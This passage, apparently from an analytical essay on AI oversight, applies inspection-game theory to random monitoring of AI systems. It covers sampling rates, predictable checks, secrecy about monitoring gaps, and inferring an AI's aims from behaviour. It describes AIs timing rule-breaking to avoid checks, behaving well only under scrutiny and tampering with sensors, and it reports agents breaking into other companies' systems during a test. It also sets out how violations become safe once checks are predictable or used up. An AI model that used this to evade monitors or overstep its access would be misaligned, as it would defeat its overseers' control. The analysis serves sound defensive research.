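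The rate of checking is harder to learn, even when checks have consequences. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is therefore $0.4 \times 0.8$, or 32%. An auditor who inspected 16 controls but spotted only 40% of their faults would have the same chance. Someone who sees only which faults lead to penalties can estimate the 32% but can't work out how many controls the auditor inspects. Deciding whether to risk a violation takes only the 32%, though, so a threat model can reasonably assume that an AI with a long record of penalties knows its chance of being caught.

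An AI may also be wrong about what a monitor or grader reacts to. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents read the public code for the test they were taking and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had found it. Many of the agents already had the right answer but carried on for days, breaking into other companies' systems for no gain in score. A better-informed AI would have had less reason to continue, so developers should be careful about counting on an AI's ignorance.

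A threat model in which the AI knows which case comes next should include how the AI found out. If the operators choose cases with fresh physical randomness, the AI can learn the choice only through a leak. *Blindfold* (2026), a paper on hiding these choices from AI agents, cites a result by Gans and Holden that random oversight deters a self-interested agent only if the agent can't learn the choice before it acts.

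A cautious defender would plan for an AI that guesses correctly about the system's backups, and wouldn't rely on it imagining backups that don't exist.

### Checks that deter even when their rate is known

If an AI can learn how often a monitor checks, the defender needs a checking rate that works even when the AI knows it. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. In an *inspection game*, one player decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break a rule.

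Suppose a violation gains an AI $G$ if nobody checks and costs it $L$ if somebody does. If the operators check a fraction $p$ of cases, at random, a violation is a bad bet when

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 9$, any rate above 10% is enough. At 11%, a violation loses the AI 0.1 on average. Even if the AI knows the rate exactly, it still does best by behaving, so the operators don't need to hide the rate.

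Announcing the rate can even save the operators money. Suppose a check costs them 1 and prevents all harm, while an unchecked violation costs them 20. If the AI always followed the rules, checks would waste money and the operators would be tempted to stop, but then the AI would start breaking the rules. When neither side can commit in advance, the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The operators check 10% of cases, which leaves the AI indifferent between following the rules and breaking them. The AI breaks the rules in 5% of cases, which leaves the operators indifferent between checking and not checking, because an unchecked case costs them an average of $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, the same as a check. Their average cost per case is therefore 1.

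If the inspector publicly commits to checking slightly more than 10% of cases, the AI does best by never breaking the rules, and the loss falls to about 0.1. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) proves that a leader should check at the same rate as an inspector who can't commit, but gets a better result.

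If the operators haven't committed to a checking rate, heavier penalties may not reduce violations. If $L$ rises from 9 to 19, a checking rate of 5% is enough to deter the AI, so the operators check half as often. The AI still breaks the rules in 5% of cases, because that figure depends only on the operators' costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a model of AI oversight. It also reports that heavier punishments reduced inspection in laboratory experiments with people, but that offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. Operators who have committed to a rate avoid the paradox by keeping to it.

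The AI also has to believe the defender's commitment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual argument that a defender can establish a reputation for any particular random strategy. But that reputation depends on people seeing the checks, and outsiders cannot see the checks of a monitor that samples silently. Its operators would need to publish results or let an outsider confirm the sampling rate.

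A fixed budget of checks is also a problem if the AI can count them, because it will know when none are left. In von Stengel's model, the inspector spreads a set number of inspections over a longer period. The other player sees each one, obeys the rules while any remain, and then breaks them freely. With $G = 1$, $L = 9$ and a single inspection to use in ten days, the inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/19, on the second with probability 1/18 if the inspection is still unused, and so on. There is a 9 in 19 chance (47%) that the inspection is used by the end of the ninth day, leaving at least one day when a violation is safe.

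If the inspector instead decides independently each day whether to inspect, with a probability just above 10%, they use about one inspection on average and every day remains risky for the AI. They need enough money for the occasional run of extra inspections. Alternatively, they can hide the inspections so that the AI can't tell when none are left.

The most important assumption behind the 10% threshold is that the AI minds the loss. If it doesn't care whether its operators shut it down or retrain it, then $L$ is zero and no rate of checking below 100% will deter it. Random checks would still help detect violations. At a rate of 10%, an AI that kept breaking the rules would have a 90% chance of being checked within 22 violations.

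The gain also has to be modest compared with the loss. If a single violation let an AI escape oversight altogether, it might be worth 1,000 instead of 1, and the operators would have to check more than 99.1% of cases. Random sampling is therefore better suited to small, repeated violations than to one that would end oversight.

Checks don't always find violations, either. If they find 80%, the checking rate has to rise to 12.5%. A check may also come too late to take back the gain. If an AI keeps a gain of 1 and receives a penalty of 9 when caught, deterring it requires a checking rate above 1/9, or about 11%, even if checks find every violation. If the gain it keeps is larger than the penalty, even checking every case won't deter it.

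Finally, the AI must not be able to predict which cases the operators will check. If it could, it could break the rules in the rest without risk. A model that can tell when it is being tested can do much the same if its operators look closely only during tests. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits as well as audits triggered by warning signs, to discourage agents from behaving well only when they expect scrutiny.

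### What to publish and what to withhold

Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that an enemy knows how they work. In an 1883 essay on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used". Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can easily change it. In random checking, the choice of which case to check next corresponds to the key, while the checking rate is part of the system that the enemy is assumed to know.

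An example shows the difference. One reviewer can watch only one of two services each day, and an intruder gains something only by attacking the unwatched one, which yields 4 if it is the first service and 1 if it is the second. If the reviewer watches the first service on a random 80% of days, the intruder can expect 0.8 from attacking either, and no other split would keep the intruder's best option below 0.8. The reviewer can therefore publish the 80% figure without raising the intruder's expected gain. But an intruder who can see which service is being watched each day will always attack the other and gain $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$ on average, twice as much.

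*Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) points out that most security game models assume the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but can't see today's choice. If that choice may leak even partly, the best schedule becomes much harder to compute.

A defender may not know how much an attacker has observed. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied this problem for systems like the one that schedules police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. They proved that the best random strategy against an attacker who has learned the probabilities is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't. The proof makes the natural assumption that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an AI running in many copies might.

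Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. If developers have already built the best protection they can, secrecy helps by forcing an attacker to work out the design first. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and hidden systems tend to be weaker. Outsiders can't report flaws in a system they can't examine, and other designers can't learn from mistakes in its design.

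Secrecy can help as an added layer because attackers often know less than the theory assumes. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the example of plainclothes police, whom an attacker may be unable to observe. Keeping the sampling rate secret is most useful to a defender who can't check often enough to deter violations. Anthropic's lowest sampling rate in August, 0.02%, would deter a violation only if the loss from being caught were about 5,000 times the gain. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of traffic also shows attackers where checks are rarest.

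But such a defender depends on the AI overestimating the rate, and can't ensure that it does. Secrecy can also backfire when the real rate is high enough to deter the AI. If operators check 20% of cases but the AI guesses 5%, it will break rules it would have followed if they had announced the real rate.

Secrecy is better suited to weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Hall and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers report a flaw privately and delay publishing it to give the owners time to repair it. Anthropic's decision to omit some weaknesses of its monitoring from its public report fits this practice if repairs follow. If a weakness has no known repair, secrecy becomes the main protection, and an AI might find the weakness anyway.

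Hall and colleagues also want developers to state precisely which threats a system does not cover. For an AI monitor, that statement is also a list of gaps, which a later model might read in training. Developers could show the full list to outside reviewers and publish a shorter one, though everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

### Overseers who only watch

The people overseeing an AI face the same limits when they try to infer its aims from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* what an AI's past decisions reveal about its decisions in new conditions. They assume that the AI chooses whatever it expects to work best, using an internal causal model that overseers can't see. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the conditions where overseers have watched the AI.

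In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the training population, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The AI will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the overseers have seen:

| Treatment | Recovery now, good blood pressure | Recovery now, other patients | Predicted recovery with the second drug, model 1 | Predicted recovery with the second drug, model 2 |
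|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 33% | 80% | 40% |

In training, treatment B cures 60% of patients and treatment A cures 40%, so an AI with either model chooses B. When patients take the second drug, an AI with the first model still chooses B, but one with the second model switches to A. The overseers can't tell from past behaviour which model their AI has.

The data limit what the AI might expect. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure. All of them recover with B and half recover with A, so the AI must expect B to cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A to cure between 20% and 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the overseers can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure in training, with the same recovery rates, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for B and 45% to 55%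 for A. The overseers could then be sure that the AI would choose B.

Overseers can therefore predict an AI's behaviour best in conditions close to those they have already seen. Bellot and colleagues show that data from several different environments narrow the bounds further. But if the AI learns that conditions have changed without learning how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

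All of this assumes that the overseers know what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose it has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of recovery as the doctors measure it. If its idea agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries, B's expected advantage over A could be anywhere from −64 to 82 percentage points, compared with −40 to 80 if it pursued measured recovery. If the overseers assume no relation between the two goals, the range is −100 to 100, and they can't use the observations to predict what the AI will choose.

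Overseers have options that an AI studying its monitor usually lacks. They can choose the AI's inputs, restart copies of it from the same state so that one test doesn't affect the next, and examine its internal computations. But the tests still have to include conditions in which the AI's possible aims would lead to different behavior, and even full access to the computations may not be enough to identify its aims.

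The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied an AI that predicts what sensors will show and chooses actions that lead to good readings. Readings can be good because things have gone well or because the AI has tampered with the sensors. ARC hopes that these two causes correspond to different mechanisms inside the AI, and that an efficient program could tell them apart.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to show how this could fail. The Fermat test for whether $n$ is prime picks a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n - a$ is divisible by $n$. Every prime passes for every $a$, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 ($3 \times 11 \times 17$). Someone who knew only the Fermat test and searched for a prime with some rare property might keep finding Carmichael numbers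 instead. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions with good predicted readings might find tampering, and might itself be unable to tell the difference.

Better primality tests exist, and ARC knows of no case in which no efficient test can separate two clearly different mechanisms. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they found a fast and reliable replacement, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from the Fermat test. The post gives a guess of about 20% for the chance that some precise version of the hopeful claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

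If no efficient test for tampering exists, examining the AI's internals won't help, because overseers would have no practical way to recognise tampering in what they found. ARC's alternatives include making the sensors so numerous and well protected that tampering is harder than doing the task properly. ARC is uneasy about relying on this, because the most capable AIs might still favour tampering and hold back only while the defenders had the advantage. The overseers would also need a containment case for the sensors, covering which ones the AI can affect and whether it can see their readings.
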